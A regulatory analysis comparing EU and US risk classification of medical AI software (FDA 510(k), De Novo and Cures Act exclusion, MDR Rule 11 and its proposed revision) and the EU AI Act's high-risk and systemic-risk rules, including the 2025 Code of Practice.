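- 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the device statute, is the usual route for class II. The maker compares its product with a "predicate", a similar device that is already legally on the market. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.
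- De Novo classification is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. A device without a predicate goes into class III automatically, even if it is fairly harmless. The maker can ask the FDA to move it to class I or II and must show that the proposed controls are sufficient. Once the FDA agrees, other makers can use the device as a predicate.
- Premarket approval is the route for class III. The maker must show with valid scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective.

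The FDA also considers severity when it decides how much software documentation a maker must submit. Makers must submit the fuller set if a flaw could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. They assess that risk as if no safeguards were in place, whereas IEC 62304 allows them to take safeguards outside the software into account first.

### Decision support outside device law

Some software for doctors is not a device in the United States at all. Congress excluded it in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, provided that it meets four conditions:

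1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

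The first condition rules out all software that reads medical scans, however well it explains its results. The third rules out software for patients. The fourth is the hardest to apply to AI, because a doctor cannot check a recommendation that comes from millions of learned values as easily as one based on a published guideline.

In September 2022 the FDA interpreted these conditions narrowly. Software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of several options, failed the third condition. The agency relaxed this in January 2026, and now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if software gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, as long as it meets the other conditions. Such a product may still legally be a device, and the FDA could change its policy without an act of Congress.

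The FDA still regards software for time-critical decisions as a device, because a doctor with minutes to act has no time to examine the basis for a recommendation.

The EU has no matching exclusion for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Under the member states' guidance, software falls outside device law if it only stores, archives, transmits or searches for data, does not serve individual patients, or has no medical purpose. Software that supports a treatment decision is a device even if every step of its reasoning is visible.

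### Three products in both systems

| Product | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reader for diabetic eye disease | Class IIb on the matrix, arguably III on the wording | Class II, through De Novo or 510(k) |
| Sepsis alert | Class IIb on the matrix, arguably III on the wording | Class II, through De Novo or 510(k) |
| Tool that summarises notes | Not a device, or class IIa, depending on its purpose | Outside device law if it meets the four conditions |

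Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Suppose software in a general practice examines photographs of the eye and decides on its own whether the patient needs a specialist. The disease usually develops over years, and timely treatment limits permanent damage, which fits the IMDRF's description of a serious situation. Software that makes a diagnosis in such a situation is in class IIb. But blindness is irreversible, so a strict reader of Rule 11 could insist on class III. If the maker instead wrote that the software only helps a specialist who examines every photograph, class IIa would be defensible.

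In 2018, the US FDA placed IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease, in class II through De Novo classification. The maker had tested it on 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not. Later products of this type can use 510(k) clearance, but the special controls still require clinical data on accuracy.

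Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, can kill within hours. Software that combines laboratory results with vital signs to warn a nurse of sepsis drives management in a critical situation, so the matrix puts it in class IIb. The monitoring branch of Rule 11 leads to the same class if the software continuously tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. A strict reading would again put the software in class III, because a missed warning may cause a death, and that class would prevail because the highest applicable one is used.

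American law also treats a sepsis alert as a device, because the decision it informs is urgent. In April 2024 the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, through De Novo classification. The agency placed it in class II because it thought special controls were enough, although the possibility of death would justify class III in Europe.

The summary tool condenses a patient's notes so that a doctor can read them faster. It handles text instead of images, and its user is a professional who can open the original notes. If it also links each statement to its source and is not meant for emergencies, it has a good case for exclusion from US device law.

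In the EU, whether software counts as a medical device depends on how its maker describes its purpose. A tool described as saving time on paperwork has no medical purpose and is not a device. If the maker advertises that the same tool picks out findings relevant to diagnosis, it provides information for medical decisions and belongs at least in class IIa, so a notified body must review it. In the United States, nobody would have to review it.

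The American exclusion is based on the assumption that the doctor will check the tool's summary against the notes. That is doubtful, because the summary is meant to spare the doctor from reading them. If the tool leaves out a penicillin allergy, nothing on the screen shows that anything is missing. This error counts as more serious under the EU approach, but a maker can avoid the EU rules by describing the tool as an aid to paperwork, even though doctors will use it in the same way.

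The US and EU requirements for the eye-disease reader and the sepsis alert are more alike than their class numbers suggest, since both require an outside review before sale. The reviewers differ more. In the US, the FDA is a public authority that decides whether the product may be sold. In the EU, the reviewer is a notified body, usually a private organisation that the manufacturer chooses and pays and that national authorities supervise.

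### Does Rule 11 put too much software in the higher classes?

Manufacturers and their advisers have criticised Rule 11 for years. The law firm Gleiss Lutz writes that it leaves almost no medical device software in class I. COCIR says this makes the EU a less attractive place to develop and sell such products, and Johner Institute, a consultancy, warns that the rule could further weaken Europe's ability to innovate.

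Doctors also criticize certification. The European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM)'s *Proposal for a Revision of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) supports strict rules in general but calls the process too complex, slow and expensive, especially for software and for devices that hospitals develop in-house. It recommends giving notified bodies more capacity so that products reach patients sooner.

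COCIR's members would save money if their products moved to a lower class, and hospitals that develop their own software would also benefit, but that does not make the complaint wrong. It is most convincing for the bottom row of the matrix, where an error is unlikely to cause lasting harm and an outside review uses up scarce capacity. It is much weaker for the critical row. An app that informs a doctor about a possible stroke and an app that lists remedies for a mild rash are both in class IIa, which is a reason to move only the second to a lower class.

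### The Commission's proposed revision

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a new version of Rule 11 as part of a wider reform in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, presented the software changes at a conference. *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that the changes aimed to match the classes to clinical risk and avoid needlessly high ones.

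Medical software with a clinical benefit would start in class I. It would then move up in these cases:

- Class III if it is for a critical situation with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration.
- Class IIb if it is for a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, or if it drives management in a critical situation.
- Class IIa if it is for a non-serious situation, drives management in a serious one, or informs management in a critical or serious one.

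Lawyers disagree about the effect. Baker McKenzie (2025) expected some software to move to lower classes and no longer need a notified body. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, the text largely confirms that almost all medical software is in class IIa or above.

The disagreement comes from the wording. COCIR points out that the class IIa case seems to include every use in a non-serious situation. Because software goes into the highest class that applies, nothing would be left in class I. The same logic could also move some software into a higher class. For example, software that only informs a doctor in a critical situation meets the description for class IIa, but arguably also the one for class III.

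The opening words of each case could also be read more generously, as applying only to software that treats or diagnoses by itself, as in the IMDRF matrix. Software that drives or informs management in a non-serious situation would then be in class I. Two of the nine cells in the matrix would move from class IIa to class I, and the other seven would keep the class that the present guidance gives them. Even on this reading, which favours manufacturers most, the reform of Rule 11 would be quite small.

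COCIR also objects to the words "drive" and "inform". Under the present guidance, the choice between them seldom decides whether a notified body is involved, because both lead to class IIa or higher. If the choice separated class I from the higher classes, a maker could avoid outside review by writing that its product "informs" doctors. This would be what Gasiola and colleagues call risk hacking.

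The association COCIR would replace the two words with a test of whether a health professional oversees the output. In a critical situation, software would be in class III without oversight and class IIa with it. In a serious situation, it would be in class IIb without oversight and class IIa with it. In a non-serious situation, it would always be in class I. COCIR argues that an inspector can check whether a doctor reviews the output before anyone acts on it and whether the doctor can overrule it.

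That is easier to verify than the difference between driving and informing. But the maker would also write the promise of oversight into the intended purpose, and a busy doctor may approve whatever the screen shows. COCIR accepts that oversight would have to be clinically meaningful. One strength of its version is that software for a critical or serious situation would always need a notified body's review, whatever oversight the maker promised. But it would still move stroke-detection software from class III to class IIa, a large drop for a safeguard that depends on people's attention.

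The reform would also loosen the reviews themselves. Notified bodies now issue certificates for up to five years. As Gleiss Lutz explains, they could instead issue certificates with no expiry date and carry out periodic reviews in proportion to the risk. They could also conduct surveillance audits every 24 months, rather than the usual 12, if earlier audits and safety data gave no cause for concern. A maker and a notified body could agree in advance on a plan for changes, so the maker would not need permission for each planned update. This matters for AI because developers often retrain their models.

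The reform is still a proposal, so the present Rule 11 remains in force. The Council of the EU's June 2026 progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*, reports that member states broadly welcomed the plan, although several worried about the combined effect of so many simplifications. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position in early December 2026 (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*) and kept most of the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). Health ministers agreed on the Council's position on 8 December (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO*, 2026). Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, after which it and the Council must agree on a common text.

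TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, responded to the ministers' agreement by warning that fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements could create safety gaps. Its members include notified bodies, which earn money from those checks. The association proposes instead to reduce the cost and extent of reviews only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety. That would save good manufacturers some money but do little for a new company with no record.

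### How much evidence does 510(k) clearance require?

Most medical AI in the United States goes through an FDA review. Nearly all of it takes the 510(k) route, which critics fault because the maker may need little clinical evidence.

In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, concluded that 510(k) clearance generally does not establish whether a device is safe and effective, because the FDA compares the device with earlier devices (predicates) that often were never assessed for safety and effectiveness themselves. The institute recommended replacing the process, but the FDA rejected that advice and made smaller changes.

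Small differences can also add up. Suppose the first scan reader finds 90% of tumours, and reviewers accept a successor as equivalent if its detection rate is at most two percentage points lower. If each maker uses the latest product as its predicate, the fifth successor could find only 80%. The FDA can prevent this by requiring a minimum accuracy in the special controls, or by comparing a new product with the best predicate instead of the latest.

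Windecker and colleagues examined the public records of 903 AI-enabled devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025). About 56% of the devices had a reported clinical performance study, while the records for 24% stated that there had been none. Only 2.4% of the studies were randomised trials. The remaining 20% of devices are hard to judge because public summaries can leave out evidence that the FDA saw, but the explicit statements about the 24% support the critics.

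The amount of evidence a product needs depends on what it does. Software that only sharpens an image may need no study in patients. The FDA requires clinical data for some types of 510(k) device, including the eye-disease readers. Testing a scan reader on stored scans with known diagnoses can measure its accuracy quite well, but cannot show whether doctors make better decisions with the software than without it. An accurate sepsis alert may save nobody if nurses receive so many warnings that they begin to ignore them.

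## High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU based its high-risk category partly on product laws such as the Medical Device Regulation. Makers of high-risk medical AI must comply with device law and with the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The category also includes software that no product safety law covers, such as programs that rank job applicants. Mistakes by these programs can keep people from getting a job but are unlikely to injure anyone.

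The high-risk rules are adopted law, but they did not yet apply in early December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Article 3(2) of the *EU AI Act* (2024) defines risk by "the probability of an occurrence of harm" and "the severity of that harm". A provider (the company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name) classifies its system under Article 6, without having to estimate either. There are two routes to high-risk status: Article 6(1) covers AI in goods that already need outside assessment under EU safety law, and Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III.

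The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain both routes with examples. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline, and they are not binding. They were apparently still drafts in early December, and the Commission's help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, describes them as awaiting formal adoption. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

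### The product route

A provider can work through Article 6(1) in three steps:

1. Find out whether one of the product laws in Annex I applies. They cover goods such as medical devices, lifts, toys, radio equipment and gas appliances.
2. Decide whether the AI system is itself the product or a safety component of it. If it is neither, it is not high-risk by this route.
3. Check whether the product law requires a third-party conformity assessment. If it does, the system is high-risk.

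The scan reader is a product in its own right, because its maker sells it separately and device law applies to it directly. Whether it is a safety component is therefore irrelevant, and only the third step matters, which is whether a notified body must assess it. Software in class IIa or above needs that assessment, so it is high-risk. Medical software in class I is not high-risk by this route, as long as device law lets its maker assess it alone.

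The European Commission sets out two tests for whether AI inside a larger product is a safety component, and meeting either is enough. A component meets the safety-function test if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, as with a system that monitors gas concentrations and orders a shutdown. It meets the failure test if its failure or malfunction would endanger health, safety or property, whatever the provider intended.

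Household gas appliances show why the draft needs both tests. Software that adjusts combustion to save energy has no safety function, but it is a safety component under the failure test if the appliance's design means that a software failure could release carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. Software that only schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would lead to a cold room or a higher bill. A system that times when lift doors close may exist for efficiency, but a malfunction could injure a passenger.

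The failure test limits what a provider can gain from careful wording, because describing the burner software differently does not change what happens when the burner goes wrong. Engineers would apply this test by studying the system's design and the ways it can fail, whereas evidence for the safety-function test comes mainly from instructions and advertising.

Probability matters little in the failure test. The Commission writes that failure must be more than a theoretical possibility, but it gives no numerical threshold. Failure includes wrong outputs, slow responses and a gradual loss of accuracy. Purely financial loss, damage to reputation and inconvenience do not count as endangerment.

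In July 2026, the European Union kept both tests and wrote more of this reasoning into the Act. The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that serve only non-safety purposes such as convenience, automation or performance, but Article 6(1b) still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Under Article 6(1c), a product does not meet the third-party condition if it needs outside assessment solely because of risks that do not affect health and safety, such as some kinds of radio interference.

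### Severity borrowed from other laws

The third-party condition connects the product route to severity. EU product laws generally allow makers of simple, low-risk goods to assess their own products but require outside assessment for riskier ones. According to the European Commission, the AI Act keeps the level of risk that each sector's law has set for a product and relies on the classes in that law.

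This saves providers a second risk classification, but the AI Act has no equivalent of medical device classes IIa, IIb and III. An app that lists remedies for a mild rash and software whose errors could kill are both high-risk and must meet the same basic AI requirements, although device law still requires a closer review of the more dangerous product.

Because the AI Act borrows from product law, a change in product law can also change which systems are high-risk under the Act. If the proposed revision of Rule 11 moved some medical software to class I, that software would normally leave the high-risk category without any amendment to the AI Act.

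### The listed uses

Annex III has eight areas:

- biometrics, such as facial recognition and software that infers emotions from faces or voices
- critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services, including credit, insurance, benefits and emergency response
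- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Annex III lists particular uses within each of these areas, so a system is not high-risk merely because somebody uses it in one of them. Examples on the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, include scoring exams, sorting CVs and scoring credit applications. The credit-scoring entry excludes software that detects financial fraud, although a bank may run both kinds of software on the same customers.

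The systems listed in Annex III vary widely in the severity of the harm they could cause, but the annex does not rank them. A failed safety component in a water system could make thousands of people ill, while a badly scored exam could deprive one student of a university place.

Article 6(3) allows a provider to take a system out of the category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. At least one of four conditions must hold:

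1. The system performs a narrow procedural task. Freshfields, a law firm, gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment that Annex III covers.

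The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour.

Suppose an employer buys three programs. One copies details from CVs into a standard table, which is a narrow procedural task. Another corrects the grammar of recruiters' finished interview reports, which improves completed work. The providers of these two programs could probably use the exception. The third ranks applicants by their likely performance. It profiles them, so it remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision.

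According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the draft guidelines do not exempt a system from the high-risk category just because a person is added to the process, though they treat the type of human involvement as possible evidence that a task is narrow or preparatory. The four conditions for exemption are also to be read narrowly. This treatment of human oversight is stricter than COCIR's proposal for medical software, under which oversight by a health professional would lower the software's class.

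Providers who use the exception decide for themselves whether it applies. They must document their assessment before they sell the system or put it into use, and national authorities can ask to see it. They must also register the system in a public EU database. The July amendments kept this duty but shortened the entry, which no longer has to include a summary of the provider's reasons. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to spot risk hacking, although authorities can still reclassify a system and fine a provider who misclassified it to avoid the rules.

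A general-purpose chatbot can rank job applicants even if its provider never mentions recruitment. The European Commission judges a product's intended purpose by everything the provider has written about it. If the instructions, contracts and advertising present the product as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help a provider whose advertising shows the chatbot choosing between job candidates. A customer who changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one can also take on the provider's duties.

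### How uses get onto the list

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new act of Parliament and Council, but only within the eight existing areas. The new use must also pose a risk at least equal to that of the systems already on the list. Article 7(2) sets out what the Commission must consider when it makes that comparison:

- the system's purpose, the nature and amount of data it uses, how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it
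- how widely people use it or are likely to use it
- harm it has already caused, or significant concerns about the likelihood of harm, as shown for example by reports to authorities
- how intense the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall disproportionately on one group
- how dependent people are on the outcome, especially if they cannot reasonably opt out
- whether the people affected are vulnerable or have much less power than the organisation using the system, for example because of their age, knowledge or finances
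- how easily somebody can correct or reverse the outcome
- how large and how likely the benefits are
- whether existing EU law already prevents the risk or offers effective redress, not counting claims for damages

The criteria in Article 7(2) cover both severity and scale. The intensity of harm relates to severity, while the extent of a system's use and the number of people affected relate to scale. Probability is considered mainly through past harm and well-founded concern about future harm. Article 7(2) does not set weights, a minimum score or a formula for combining the criteria. It also limits the reversibility criterion by ruling out treating harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

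Software that screens applicants for private flats isn't named in Annex III, though lawyers could argue that housing belongs to the area of essential private services. A wrongful rejection could leave a family without a home, and another tenant might have moved in by the time somebody corrected the error. Applicants usually have less power than landlords, and they could not easily opt out if most large landlords used similar software. However, the software could speed up lettings, and discrimination law already offers some protection. Before adding the software to Annex III, the Commission would have to decide whether the risk at least matches that of listed systems such as credit scoring.

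That decision would apply to a use, not to a single product. If the Commission added tenant screening, even a carefully tested program would count as high-risk unless the Article 6(3) exception applied. Until then, a reckless tenant-screening program stays outside the category, however badly it would score on the Article 7(2) criteria. Neither a provider nor a national authority can use a single product's score on those criteria to take it off the list or add it.

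The Commission must review the list every year. It can remove a use only if it finds that the systems no longer pose significant risks and that removal would not reduce the overall level of protection.

### When a notified body is required

High-risk status often brings no outside audit. Under Article 43, an outside body must assess the system before release in three cases:

1. The system is, or is part of, a product under Section A of Annex I, and the relevant product law requires a notified body. Medical devices in class IIa or above are an example.
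2. The product law lets makers assess their own goods if they apply harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance), but the maker has not met that condition. It must have covered all the relevant requirements of the product law in this way. It must also have covered all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, through harmonised standards or through common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them.
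3. The system is one of the biometric systems in Annex III, and its provider has not fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, or none are available. If the EU has accepted a standard only with a restriction, the notified body must assess the restricted part.

In the other seven areas of Annex III, providers assess their own systems. They check their quality management, compare their technical documents with the Act's requirements and confirm that development and monitoring followed those documents. They then sign a declaration of conformity. An authority may inspect the system later, but no outside body has to review it before release.

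| High-risk system | Assessor before release | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Scan reader in class IIa or above | Notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in a toy, all relevant standards applied | Maker may assess it alone | 2 August 2028 |
| Facial recognition, standards not fully applied | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Facial recognition, all relevant standards applied | Provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
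| CV ranking or credit scoring | Provider | 2 December 2027 |

The toy remains high-risk even though its maker may choose to assess it without a third party, because the European Commission considers the compulsory use of standards equivalent to third-party assessment when classifying products. A product can therefore be high-risk because the law covering it provides for third-party assessment, and still reach the market without undergoing it.

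Whether providers of listed biometric systems need a notified body depends largely on whether harmonised standards are ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. If the rules had applied then, and the Commission had offered no common specifications, all of these providers would have needed a notified body.

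Two special rules change who does the biometric assessment. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority does the assessment instead of a notified body. If a company builds the system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is usually responsible, but it must delegate the work to a notified body.

When a notified body does assess a system, it can obtain the training and test data where necessary, ask for more tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can also examine the model itself once it has exhausted other reasonable ways to check compliance.

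The division between outside assessment and self-assessment does not closely follow the severity of possible harm. An app that lists remedies for a rash needs assessment by a notified body, but software that ranks emergency calls for the fire brigade does not, although a wrong ranking could leave people in a burning building. In recital 125 of the Act, EU lawmakers considered it appropriate to limit outside assessment of high-risk systems unrelated to products, at least at first, because professional certifiers' experience was in product safety and these systems posed different kinds of risk.

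Certifiers' limited experience is a reason to delay outside assessment, but it does not show that self-assessment is safe enough for emergency dispatch. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend notified-body assessment to the other seven high-risk areas. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider how well self-assessment controls the risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

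### What the 2026 amendments changed for medical devices

The July amendments left medical devices directly under the AI Act. Products in Section A of the Act's Annex I must meet its requirements for high-risk systems. For products in Section B, such as cars, trains and aircraft, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and legislators write corresponding AI requirements into the product laws instead. The European Union moved only machinery from Section A to Section B. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and the parallel regulation on diagnostic tests, such as blood tests, remain in Section A.

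The high-risk requirements for medical AI will now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Models already on the market by then can stay on sale without meeting the requirements unless their design changes significantly. This exemption covers every copy of a model if its maker lawfully sold at least one before the deadline. It spares hospitals from losing products they rely on, but it also gives makers a reason to postpone major improvements.

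By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary law, that identify where product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does. In those areas it can limit specific AI Act duties, provided that overall protection does not fall. Device makers may benefit because the MDR already requires risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale, but how much they benefit will depend on the acts, which the Commission has yet to write.

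Under the amended Act, the notified body that examines a medical device under the MDR will check the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure. Article 43(3) now expressly includes in this check an assessment of the maker's quality management under the AI Act. Notified bodies that already work under device law may carry out these checks if authorities have verified that they meet certain requirements, including independence and expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules apply to devices. Where device law provides for it, a single application covers both laws.

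The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise device law would move medical devices to Section B, but Parliament and the Council had not adopted it by early December 2026. Until they do, the scan reader's maker should prepare for both the AI Act and device law.

### The case against a list

Novelli and colleagues criticised the draft Act for relying on broad fields of use and wanted assessors to construct scenarios instead. Each scenario would combine the hazard, the people exposed to it, their vulnerability and the measures available in response. The researchers adapted this scheme from work on climate risk.

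Three invented products illustrate the objection. A small firm uses a program to rank 200 job applicants a year, but a recruiter still reads every application. A recruitment platform uses another program to rank 2 million applicants and automatically reject the lower half. A letting agency uses tenant-screening software that rejects 100,000 people a year.

Under the Act, both hiring programs are high-risk and both providers assess themselves. If 1% of each program's rankings are seriously wrong, the errors affect two people a year at the small firm and 20,000 on the platform. The tenant-screening software is not high-risk, though it may do more damage than the small firm's program. So the criticism is correct that the list can include systems that do little harm and omit more harmful ones. The Article 6(3) exception can exempt some harmless systems, but not the small firm's program, because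 it profiles applicants. No comparable provision covers a dangerous system whose use is not on the list.

Supporters of lists can reply that they are predictable and easy to apply. A company knows whether its product ranks job applicants, and two companies with the same product should reach the same answer. The draft guidelines, as quoted by the compliance company Modulos, describe Annex III as an exhaustive list that spares most systems in the listed areas unnecessary burdens. A scenario assessment would require estimates of exposure and vulnerability that a small provider may be unable to make. It would also give providers more assumptions to adjust in their own favour.

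The list is less simple than that reply suggests. The Commission's draft guidelines run to 451 numbered paragraphs, and companies will still argue about whether a task is merely preparatory. Still, reading the relevant pages takes much less work than estimating how often a system will harm people and how badly. A company also needs to know its duties before it has any evidence from the system's use.

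The reply is therefore convincing about which systems should be classed as high-risk, but weaker about what should happen after that. The Act requires each provider of a high-risk system to assess and reduce that system's own risks, so the platform must deal with dangers that the small firm does not face. But both providers assess their own compliance. A scenario assessment of the kind Novelli and colleagues proposed would be more useful at this later stage, to decide which of the listed systems also need an outside review. The Commission could take that approach by using its power under Article 43(6), although the Act leaves open whether the Commission may treat the platform and the small firm differently when their systems have the same use.

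## Systemic risk in EU law

The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk because of its purpose, such as ranking job applicants. A general-purpose model can rank applicants, write software and answer chemistry questions, so it is hard to judge from its purpose how much harm it could do. The Act therefore has a separate category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

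### The definition

In Article 3(65), the European Union defines systemic risk in a single long sentence with four parts:

1. The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market.
3. That impact comes from the models' reach, or from negative effects that have already occurred or that somebody could reasonably foresee. The effects can be on people's health or safety, on security, on fundamental rights or on society in general.
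4. It can spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as models improve. Suppose a frontier model can help an attacker make a biological weapon, and two years later most models can do the same. The old model is as dangerous as before, but its developer could argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models.

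The third part joins reach and negative effects with "or", so on a literal reading a model could qualify simply because very many people use it. But the Act's general definition of risk requires some possible harm, so wide use alone is probably not enough.

The fourth part is why scale matters more here than in device law. A flaw in one company's scan reader affects the patients of the hospitals that bought it, but a flaw in a general-purpose model that fifty medical products rely on can affect patients of all fifty at once, and the products' makers may be unable to fix it.

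The definition does not set a minimum probability. It also does not set a number of deaths or a sum of money, whereas the Illinois law sets both.

### How a model enters the category

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts.

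A provider whose model meets the first condition must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

When the Commission considers designating a model itself, it applies the criteria in Annex XIII:

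- the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing power used in training, or substitutes such as its cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on tests of capability, including how autonomously the model works, how well it learns new tasks and what tools it can use
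- its impact on the EU market through its reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered individual users

The last two criteria measure exposure, which is closer to scale than to severity. The figure of 10,000 business users measures exposure only roughly, because a business may pass the model on to a million customers or to none. The annex sets no threshold for individual users and gives no weights for combining the criteria. It allows the Commission to designate a small model trained on biological sequences, even if the model is far below the computing threshold.

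Article 55 requires providers of models in the category to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. It does not require providers to use a notified body or any other outside auditor.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code's chapter on safety and security, reproduced online as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

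Every signatory must assess four specified risks:

- **Weapons:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

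Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code gives examples such as major accidents and damage to public mental health, privacy and democratic processes. The features that contribute to a systemic risk include how fast it can materialise, whether it can set off further risks and how hard the damage is to reverse.

For each risk, the provider develops scenarios, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The provider then compares the model with the risk tiers it set in its own safety framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must exceed the model's current capabilities. For risks other than the four listed, the provider may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

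For chemical weapons, for example, a provider might set a lower risk tier for a model that saves a trained chemist some time and a higher one for a model that guides a beginner through the whole process. It would state in advance which safeguards each tier requires. The provider may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a margin for testing errors and for safeguards that attackers might get around. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model, or restrict or withhold it.

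The provider makes this decision itself. It must justify its risk tiers, but the Code does not set the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The provider must give a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time of release. If the office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The Code does not require the office's approval before release.

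The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the type of harm. A provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to a person's health. If the deadlines were based on severity alone, a death would have the shortest one. The order makes more sense if the purpose is to stop harm from spreading, since an attack on a power grid or a stolen model can affect many more people within days.

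### When outside evaluators are required

Signatories to the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must not depend on the signatory financially or take direction from it on their conclusions. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards where the tests require it. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

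One of two exceptions lets a provider go without external evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones despite starting its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could become common because few competent evaluators are available.

The second is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already been through the full assessment. The new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk. The provider must also not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation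 FAR.AI, called this clause "pretty broad ranging". The speaker gave the example of a developer training Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it may not need to repeat the whole process for Sonnet.

The exception saves scarce expertise for the models most likely to present new dangers. But it depends on the provider's own comparison, and a smaller model can still do more total harm if its low price attracts many more users.

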